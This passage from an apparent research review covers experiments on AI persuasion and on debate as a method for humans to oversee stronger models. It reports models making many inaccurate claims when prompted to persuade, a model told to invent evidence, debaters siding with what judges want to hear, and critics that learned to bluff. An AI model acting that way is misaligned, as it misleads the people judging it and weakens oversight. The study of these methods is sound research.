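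In the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern. They don't know why more claims help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters most to a given listener, or listeners might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

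These explanations suggest different advice for the bridge's advocate. If a long list works because it includes the right argument, he could listen first, then give the resident only the fact that matters to her. The results on personalisation cast some doubt on this approach. In the first of the three British studies, some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the later studies, the models or the systems that picked their replies could also use details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added a full point. Either people respond to much the same arguments, or these models were poor at using what they knew about the listener.

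### Training for persuasion and the cost in accuracy

The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive through post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. A reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, worked better. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one.

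This raised the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, improved by 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average.

The researchers cite the reward model as further evidence that information matters, because it also increased the number of claims. But the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The reward model must have been selecting mainly for something else, such as better claims or explanations.

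The information prompt made models less accurate. These are the shares of claims that the researchers' automated fact-checker rated as mostly accurate in the third study:

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% |

The fact-checker was a model with access to web search, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The later GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation with the information prompt and 9 with the other prompts. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average share that were inaccurate gives roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation with the information prompt and two with the others.

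The information prompt doesn't seem to have worked because of false claims. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth, the model was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, though, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

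### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

Campaigns often want people to act, and the best way to achieve that may differ from the best way to change opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with a persuading model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, with different prompts and newer models, the increase was 19.7 points.

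The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase agreement with the petition, but it raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign raised signatures by 21.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised them the most, by 23.7 points.

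Another strategy, commitment escalation, raised signatures by 20.6 points. The model begins with values it can present as shared, then asks for increasingly specific commitments and finally a pledge. Of the eight strategies, this one came closest to building on common ground, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the shared values from that of the requests.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a strategy changed attitudes and how much it increased signing. The coefficient was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial relationship. The 95% interval for the eight strategies runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, by a standard approximation.

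In the first experiment, the information prompt increased support for the petition almost three times as much as other prompts did, but it produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, it produced somewhat fewer. Facts about an issue can therefore get people to act, but they are no better at this than other strategies.

One reason may be that different people were responding. Attitudes shifted mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from those who did. A resident who already wants the bridge doesn't need more figures about the ferry, but she may need a reason to sign today. Facts about what her signature would achieve can also give her that reason. The AI's instructions in the donation contest called for facts of this kind.

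### Why the forum and the experiments might disagree

Nobody assigned the moves on Reddit, so the concessions may not have caused the deltas. The British experiment assigned prompts at random, which makes its results stronger evidence of cause and effect. But it assigned whole prompts, not numbers of claims, and the information prompt also included instructions to use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case. The experiment shows that this combination worked better than the other prompts, but it is less conclusive about whether the number of claims was the reason.

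The two kinds of study also measure different things. Someone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has published an opinion and must publicly award a "delta" to a reply that changes it. A paid participant privately rates a stance chosen by researchers. A move from 40 to 52 on that rating is a large effect in an experiment but might never earn a delta. A concession from the person arguing may make it less embarrassing to admit a change of mind, which matters more on a forum than in a private rating.

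Forum users may also know more about the subjects they raise, so fewer of the facts they read will be new to them. The contests with experts offer some support for this idea. AI's lead over the human persuaders was modestly larger among targets who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Facts can also persuade people who initially disagree. In the British experiment, the average conversation moved these people by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants, though they also had more room to move.

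The models may also have been bad at listening. The researchers stress that their results apply only to these strategies as language models carried them out. GPT-4o's ratings of 1,000 sampled conversations indicate that the models mainly used their assigned strategy, but no people checked how well they used it. People may also find a machine's empathy less convincing than a person's.

However, the evidence from human persuaders gives little reason to think more skilful listening would have won. In 71% of the human conversations in the contests, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the others. This is only suggestive, because the persuaders chose and described their own strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which adding high-quality, nonjudgmental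 listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

The most plausible way to reconcile the findings on concession is that it works alongside facts. Deep canvassing replaced many of the model's claims with questions, but an advocate can briefly concede "You're right, a bridge costs far more to build" and still have room for evidence. The challenger in the salary exchange did much the same.

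Combining strategies can still leave less room for facts. In the third British study, the mixed prompt produced little more than half as many claims as the information prompt and moved attitudes by about a point less. A short concession should reduce the number of claims and the attitude change by much less. But no experiment described here tested whether adding one makes the same facts more persuasive.

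### Judges may respond differently

These explanations concern people deciding what they themselves believe. A debate judge has no public position to give up, so a concession can't make that easier, and it may help the other side. With a model judge, a debater who adds facts could also win just because the argument is longer.

Results with models don't all favour facts over common ground either. Arnesen and colleagues' debater learned to quote more evidence, while Han and colleagues' persuader learned to appeal to common ground. But the debater's judge couldn't read the story, and the persuader's target had instructions to start out opposed, so the bridge's advocate can't use either result to predict how a resident will react.

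### An experiment that could decide the matter

To find out which matters more, researchers would have to vary concession and the number of claims separately while keeping the length and speed of messages the same. Each of these replies to the resident is 26 words long:

| | No concession | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| One claim for the bridge | Storms stopped the ferry on 31 days last year. A town can't plan around the weather, and people need to know they can get to work. | You're right, a bridge costs far more to build. But storms stopped the ferry on 31 days last year, and people need to get to work. |
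| Three claims for the bridge | Storms stopped the ferry on 31 days last year, and repairs took another 12. Its engines are 40 years old, so we should expect more breakdowns. | You're right, a bridge costs far more to build. But storms cost the ferry 31 days, repairs cost 12, and its engines are 40 years old. |

A concession can contain a fact-checkable claim, as it does here, so the researchers would need to count the claims for each side separately. They would also need people to confirm that the concessions grant something the listener believes and don't merely flatter her. If they used only claims checked in advance, accuracy wouldn't vary with the number of claims.

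If software randomly assigned people to the four versions, the researchers could estimate

attitude shift = a + b × concession + c × extra claims + d × concession × extra claims

where "concession" and "extra claims" are each 1 if present and 0 if not. Here, b is the effect of a concession when there is only one claim per reply, and c is the effect of extra claims without a concession. If d is positive, facts work better after a concession, and the forum and the experiments may each have captured part of the same effect.

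The British data give an idea of how many people this would take. After adjusting for their first rating, participants' final ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point average effect of concession at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

(2 × 2.8 × 16)² ≈ 8,000 conversations

divided equally among the four versions. (The 2.8 combines the significance level with the desired chance of detection.) Detecting a value of 1 point for d would take four times as many, or about 32,000. That is a large experiment, but the British one was larger.

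The researchers could also offer each participant a real petition to sign at the end. With 8,000 people, they could detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in signing rates between those who received a concession and those who didn't. Repeating the experiment with people who had posted their opinions and asked others to challenge them would show whether concession matters more to them than to paid participants.

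## Whether the side that wins is the side that is right

Debate training rewards a model for winning, so it encourages true answers only if the right side tends to win. Suppose experimenters give one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge picks the right answer with probability a. A debater then earns an average of a when it is right and 1 − a when it is wrong, so the advantage of being right is

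a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

If the judge is right 90% of the time, arguing for the right answer has an advantage of 0.8 over arguing for the wrong one. At 60% the advantage is 0.2, and below 50% it is negative, so training would favour the wrong answer. Supporters of debate training expect the judge's accuracy to be well above 50% and to rise as debaters improve. Sceptics expect it to fall once debaters learn where the judge makes mistakes.

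High accuracy after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped, because the judges may have known the answer already. Accuracy can also rise without the judges learning anything. If they all start out wrong and become so confused that they guess between two answers, their accuracy will go from 0% to about 50%. Researchers therefore need to compare judges' answers before and after the debate, and to include both judges who start out right and ones who start out wrong.

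### A hundred pairs of claims

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around this comparison. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people follow closely, including quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and nuclear fusion. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten matching pairs of specific claims, for 100 pairs in total.

For supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has built reliable ones. The matching false claim is that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and concluded it wasn't viable. The true claim is that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

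Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, writing simultaneously and using at most 100 words a turn. Each debater had to argue in line with the general statement on its side, because models trained to be honest might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The human judges had instructions not to look anything up, so they had to decide which debater to believe about Concorde.

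Each judge chose between the two general statements, then between the two specific claims, and after the debate chose between the specific claims again. About half the judges started with the wrong general statement. In the experiments, people made 507 decisions and models made more than 75,000. The researchers took the true claims from sources such as NASA, but no specialists checked the pairs.

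### How people's answers changed

Debate corrected many more people than it misled, while consultancy did not:

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

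Confusion alone does not explain the rise after debate, because only 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it, whereas about 19 would have done so by guessing. The rise remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 41% of the people who were wrong switched to the right answer and 44% of those who were right switched to the wrong one, roughly as one would expect if people trust a lone adviser whichever side it argues for. Consultancy also raised average confidence by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 for debate.

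However, 57.6% isn't much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67% by a standard approximation, so it includes 50%. By the formula above, the advantage of being right would be only 0.15. Among judges who began with the wrong general belief, it would be −0.11, because the false side still won 25 of the 45 debates.

Two other groups provide a check because they read debates and answered in the same way before moving on to a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other, but neither rise was significant after correction. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The combined result makes it unlikely that people were merely guessing after the debate, but it suggests a gain of about 10 points instead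 of 16.

Judges' confidence after a debate was some guide to whether their verdicts were correct. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those in which the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train only on these high-confidence verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts. Training would also then reward debaters for making judges overconfident, and nobody has tested whether the link between confidence and accuracy would survive that.

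After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who has learned that Concorde flew passengers should also do better on a question about its fatal accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the lesson carried over, but the result wasn't significantly different from chance, so the evidence is weak.

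### Models that already knew the answer

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. But most of the models were much more accurate than people, both before and after the debates:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
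| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debates gave them little new information. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, but the gain was barely statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate in debate, though not significantly at the 5% level. In consultancy, its accuracy fell significantly, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The clearest harm was to Gemma, a small open model whose accuracy fell from fairly good to slightly worse than guessing.

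To study models that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold one of the two general beliefs. Among the models assigned the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results may reflect how the models followed instructions more than what they believed, because the instructions told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model could reasonably prioritize either instruction.

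### Whether the critic knows more than the judge

If debate works by supplying knowledge, its value should depend on how much better informed the debaters are. The five pairings of players and judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* fit this expectation. Elasky and colleagues compared open consultancy with a debate in which a critic decided whether to agree with the proposed solution, and measured the gain in macro-F1:

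| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer, consultancy | Judge checked the answer, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

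The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges did this less often when there was a critic.

The critics in those two pairings also assessed answers no better than the unaided judge, although they solved more of the problems themselves. After the debate in the three successful pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, having in effect acquired the critic's ability to assess the answer.

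In the successful pairings, judges improved mainly by catching errors. They accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected right answers about as often. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later exchanges left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether adding any second speaker would help. On programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic still didn't do as well as debate. But the size of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the first Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

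The five pairings can't show whether the critic's knowledge or the judge's checking matters more, because every knowledgeable critic faced a judge who checked. These critics also had no reward for attacking correct solutions. The critics that learned to bluff in Wells and colleagues' training runs did have that reward, so a critic can know the truth and still not pass it on.

### Judges with strong opinions

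People may have firm views on a subject before they judge a debate about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Together they judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies about claims that researchers had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, with access to reference sources that the judges couldn't see. Judges could ask questions between rounds.

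Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%:

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The contrast between the two groups is also uncertain, because debate's advantage did not depend significantly on a judge's views in a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person (p = 0.13).

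This experiment is a limited test of prejudice, because the sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. A general opinion about masks doesn't settle that, and a person who trusts masks might even get it wrong. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments are better evidence about judges whose background beliefs mislead them. In those experiments, the wrong general belief directly implied the wrong specific claim, and only 20% of the people who held it started with the right answer.

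In the consultancies, a single consultant often changed the judge's mind, and did so more often when arguing for the truth. Judges who had been right abandoned the right answer in 51% of sessions when the consultant argued for a false one, compared with 75% of sessions in which a consultant arguing for the truth won over a judge who had been wrong. Similarly, in the British persuasion experiments, the prompt that moved people furthest also made the models' claims less accurate.

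Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas based on the judges' backgrounds and beliefs. With these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. In debates, however, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts no more often with a persona (66%) than without one (68%), so a model with a persona may be a good judge but is a poor way to predict what the people it imitates will decide.

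### Adding more judges

Carro and colleagues got their most accurate human verdicts by combining votes. They grouped the answers people had given after reading a debate into 72 panels of three, with everyone on a panel having read about the same claim. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them.

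Voting strengthens the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right about 41% of the time. In the panels where most members began with the wrong general belief, weighted votes after the debates were right 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% in the other panels.

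Discussion helped people less than voting did. The 127 people who discussed the debate in small groups went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a negligible change, while their average confidence rose by 5 points.

Panels of models have a further problem, because their members tend to be wrong about the same things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model judges on 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

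k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompts didn't remove the shared errors. Neither experiment involved debates, but the formula makes it less surprising that Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from enlarging their model panels from three judges to seven.

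The model panels also show why panel members should differ. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, minority members who were right gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, those who were right gave it up 11.1% of the time and those who were wrong adopted it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

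Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, by contrast, lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels whose majority started with the right belief. The mixed and uniform panels differed in both models and personas, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two a developer should vary.

### What else decides a debate

A debater's own opinion can affect whether it wins. In 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked four models for their views on 300 moral and opinion questions. They kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded, then had the models argue both for and against their own views. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their stated views. Consultants also won more often when arguing for their stated views, whether or not they had chosen the position.

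The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It could equally mean that the judge and the debaters tended to favor the same answers. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it usually chose the same side of a question no matter who was arguing. If models trained on similar text favor similar answers, a debater arguing for the answer it favors will often be arguing for the judge's as well. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody measured which answers the judge favored beforehand and the questions had no agreed answers.

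A different model, GPT-5-chat, then compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debaters' own views. It rated the arguments that went against those views as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. The arguments it rated higher weren't the ones that won, so scoring the quality of arguments could lead to a different conclusion than counting wins.

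The debaters also preferred to say what they thought the judge wanted to hear. When Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose values conflicted with its own view, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without that description, it rarely abandoned its own view. A debater that chooses its side this way gives the judge no independent evidence about which side is right.

In the sequential debates, speaking second was also a large advantage in all but one pairing. In 2026, Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having the debaters write simultaneously and presenting the arguments in both orders.

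Human judges have similar weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports that 369 people were, on average, 8.6 percentage points more likely to side with the debater whose case carried a bias, whether or not that debater was right.

### When the right side has won

The right side has won most reliably when it could show the judge something the judge didn't know but could check. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy using verified quotations from a story they couldn't read. An input on which a program fails is the same kind of evidence. Carro and colleagues' judges, in 2026, had no such evidence and reached 57.6%. That probably explains much of the difference, although the questions and debaters differed too.

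The judge also has to be able to use what she is shown. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that on tasks without a hidden text, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that their results with model judges fit this pattern, since Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters in ability to need them. Human judges gained more, even though their gap with the debaters was presumably the largest, so ability alone can't explain who benefits. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the gap directly, and they call their interpretation tentative.

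A judge's false background belief can outweigh a good argument. Recruiting more judges helps only if enough of them don't share that belief. Developers can check this by asking the judges about it before the debate.

The debaters in these experiments hadn't trained against their judges either. When models have trained this way, the right side has kept its advantage in Arnesen and colleagues' short training runs on hidden stories and in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates with strict word limits. But the judge became much less accurate in Wells and colleagues' longer format.

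## What the transcripts and scores can tell an evaluator

An evaluator who asks whether a model is persuasive could have any of several questions in mind, and no single game answers them all:

| Question | Game | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| How far can the model move people? | Chats with human targets, plus control chats | Attitude shift, or actions such as donations |
| By what means? | The same chats, with randomly assigned strategies | Differences between strategies, with labelled moves as a check |
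| Does it stay accurate? | The same chats | Number of claims, and the share that are accurate |
| Does it resist bad arguments? | Chats in which the model is the target and hears both good and bad arguments | Right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected |
| Can a judge be trusted to score it? | Debates on questions with known answers | The judge's MCC |
| Will it argue for something harmful? | Requests to do so | Share of requests it accepts |

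An evaluator can easily choose a game that doesn't measure what they want to know. For example, an Elo rating from debates in front of a model judge shows which debater that judge prefers, but not how far either debater could shift a voter's opinion.

### What to record

For each conversation, the evaluator should note which side the persuader argued and who chose it, because a model that picks its own side may pick the easier one. The target's starting belief matters because someone who begins at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. The record should also include a belief rating after each of the persuader's messages.

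The transcript should include the length and time of every message, so that the evaluator can tell a better argument from a longer or faster one. Coders can label the moves and mark the fact-checkable claims for a checker to look up. The evaluator also needs control conversations in which people rate the same proposition at the same points.

Evaluators also need to record whether targets knew that the persuader was an AI, because they can't compare tests without that information. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, played audio versions of debates to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who didn't know about the AI reported changing their position in 62% of cases, compared with about 34% in the two groups who did. Tomaino found the opposite in written conversations, and groups of five are too small to settle the question.

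### From four messages to a result

In an invented conversation from the ferry town, a resident rates her agreement with the bridge proposition at 40, and the evaluator assigns the model to argue for the bridge. The model's second message is "Storms stopped the ferry on 31 days last year, and repairs stopped it on another 12. The bridge would pay for itself in nine years."

A coder labels this message as evidence and counts three fact-checkable claims. The ferry's log confirms the 31 days and the 12. According to the engineers' report, however, the bridge would take 22 years to pay for itself, so only two of the three claims are accurate. After treating all four messages this way, the evaluator has this record:

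| | Words | Seconds to send | Moves | Accurate claims | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | | | | | 40 |
| Message 1 | 26 | 18 | Concession, evidence | 2 of 2 | 44 |
| Message 2 | 23 | 15 | Evidence | 2 of 3 | 58 |
| Message 3 | 30 | 20 | Reframing | none made | 55 |
| Message 4 | 21 | 17 | Empathy | none made | 52 |

Her final rating, after the chat ends, is also 52. The shift is

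(rating after − rating before) × s

where s is 1 if the model argued for the proposition and −1 if it argued against. Hers is (52 − 40) × 1 = 12. If the model had argued against the bridge and moved another resident from 70 to 61, that shift would be (61 − 70) × (−1) = 9.

The resident's agreement rose by 14 points after the message with the false claim, then fell by 6. This is a reason to look into the claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim caused the rise, because the same message also made two accurate claims. To find out, the evaluator could randomly assign other residents to read the message with or without the nine-year figure.

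Now suppose that 400 residents talk with the model and another 400 have a control chat. The average shifts are 12 and 2 points, and the standard deviation in each group is 16. The effect is 10 points, with a standard error of

√(16² / 400 + 16² / 400) ≈ 1.13

and the 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 1.13, or about 7.8 to 12.2. If the other conversations resembled this one in length and accuracy, the evaluator could report that the model raised agreement by 10 points (7.8 to 12.2) compared with a control chat, using four messages averaging 25 words, and that 80% of its claims were accurate.

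### What ratings after each message add

Moore collected such ratings from Americans who talked with GPT-5, mostly over four turns. Some discussed set propositions, such as "Social media are making people stupid". Others discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job, and a third group talked with the model aloud. In all three groups, people moved further in GPT-5's direction than people in the control group, who discussed an unrelated topic. For example, someone in the control group might rate the social media proposition but discuss whether dogs are better than cats. Judging from the group sizes, only nine people had a control chat, so the size of GPT-5's effect is uncertain.

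Eighty-four people gave ratings after each message, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into two groups. The 44 people in one group changed their ratings by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and the 40 in the other by about 44. The overall average, about 23 points, describes neither group well. People in the second group moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back, which before-and-after ratings alone would have hidden.

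This algorithm will divide any set of data into as many groups as the researcher requests, so the clusters don't prove that there are two kinds of people. Moore also notes that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved. But the drift back means that a test's result can depend on when the conversation stops. If the ferry-town conversation had ended after the second message, the resident's shift would have been 18 points instead of 12.

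GPT-5.1 rated GPT-5's messages for their use of logic, emotion and authority. In the 32 conversations analysed, people who received more appeals to authority changed their views less (p = 0.048), while logic and emotion had no clear association with the change. This is weak evidence because three associations were tested, but Moore found the same negative association for authority in 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' earlier experiment (p = 0.031). GPT-5 may have appealed to authority when people were already resisting. Asking people to rate their views after each message could help test this by showing whether the appeals came before or after the resistance.

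Moore had GPT-5 argue against whichever side a participant leaned towards, so everyone had room to move towards its position. This makes the control group essential, because people whose first rating happens to be unusually high tend to give a lower one next time, whatever they have discussed. Unless the evaluator subtracts the control group's shift, the formula includes that drift in the persuasion score.

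Asking people for ratings repeatedly during a conversation may affect their answers. Someone who has just entered 44 may stay near it to appear consistent. An evaluator can check for this by asking some people for ratings only before and after the conversation, then comparing their final ratings with those of people who were also asked during it.

### Whether a model can grade the debates

Reading hundreds of transcripts is slow, so evaluators often ask a model to do it. De Wynter and Yuan tested how well this works on 51 debates. In 38, a person chose a topic and debated it with ChatGPT or with a version of GPT-4 Turbo that followed a set of debating rules. The other 13 were between models. Afterwards, 11% of the people who had debated the GPT-4 Turbo version said they had changed their position.

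Five professional annotators then read the transcripts without knowing that some of the players were models. They scored each argument on points such as whether it gave reasons and whether those reasons were relevant, and they picked a winner. Four models did the same, using the same guidelines:

| | Annotators | Model graders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the arguments (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.86 with one another | About 0.3 at most with the annotators, on average |
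| Debates won by Player 2 | 37% | 62% |
| Draws | 24% | 0 to 4% |
| Winner also had the higher total for its arguments | 73% | 55% |

De Wynter and Yuan had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 debate, and used GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-3.5 to grade. Because the debaters and graders were different models, the experiment doesn't quite show what they conclude, that models can persuade people in a debate without understanding it. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may grade better.

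The annotators also agreed far less about winners than about individual arguments. Their agreement on winners was 0.41, while GPT-4o's agreement with their combined verdict was 0.49. A combined verdict is steadier than any one person's, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4o seems to have been about as good at naming a winner as the annotators were. The graders did much worse at assessing individual arguments, where the annotators rarely disagreed.

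The graders' preference for Player 2 matters because Player 2 was the model in the debates with people. Draws account for part of the 25-point gap between the graders and the annotators. When they named a winner, annotators chose Player 2 about 49% of the time and the graders about 63%, a gap of 14 points. The graders may have preferred text written by a model or whichever player spoke second. Swapping the players' labels and order would help separate these explanations.

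An evaluator can still use a model grader for narrow questions, such as whether a message contains a reason, after comparing its answers with people's on a sample of the same transcripts. The evaluator can also check, without human labels, whether the grader gives the higher total score to the side it picks as the winner. DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 35% of debates, which would be reason enough to replace it.

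Even a reliable grader's verdict can't substitute for listeners' own ratings. Some of de Wynter and Yuan's listeners slightly agreed with the AI's position but still named its opponent the winner. A model that reads only the transcript also has no access to what the audience believed beforehand.

### When a simulated listener can stand in for a person

Recruiting people is expensive, so many researchers have a model play the listener. Moore compared three ways to do this. In the simplest, an ordinary model received the listener's opening belief and then responded to the persuader. In another, the model also received a map of related beliefs, such as the belief that short videos reduce people's attention spans.

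The most elaborate version kept the map outside the language model as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. At each turn, a model split the persuader's message into separate points, a fixed rule raised or lowered the relevant probabilities, and a model wrote a reply that matched the updated probabilities.

To see whether these targets responded to arguments or just gave way, Moore compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" (or "false"), followed by the proposition. The two targets without a working network moved about 8 and 10 points further in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5. The target with a working network moved about 7 points less for the repeated sentence. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the simplest target by less than 1 point, while the repeated sentence moved it by 89.

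Moore then ranked five recent models and the repeated sentence as persuaders. The sentence came second against the simplest target, first against the one with the map in its instructions, and last against the network. An evaluator using one of the first two targets might have concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were less persuasive than one repeated sentence.

There is much stronger evidence that the other targets don't behave like people than that the network does. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for human-likeness out of 100, giving the network 81, real people 80 and the other targets about 64. But a smaller GPT-5.4 model wrote the network's replies, and a model may rate writing from its own family as more natural.

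Moore also tested how well each target predicted the beliefs of real people who had started from similar positions. The average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for both of the others and 0.151 for other real people. The test used only one proposition, and the differences were tiny. Real people probably did worst because their answers vary widely, and a guess near the average is usually closer to a given person's answer than another person's answer is. So a low error on this test doesn't show that a simulator behaves like a person.

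Cheng and colleagues took a more mathematical approach by giving models an equation for changing their beliefs. One of their equations, Grether's model, can be written as

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

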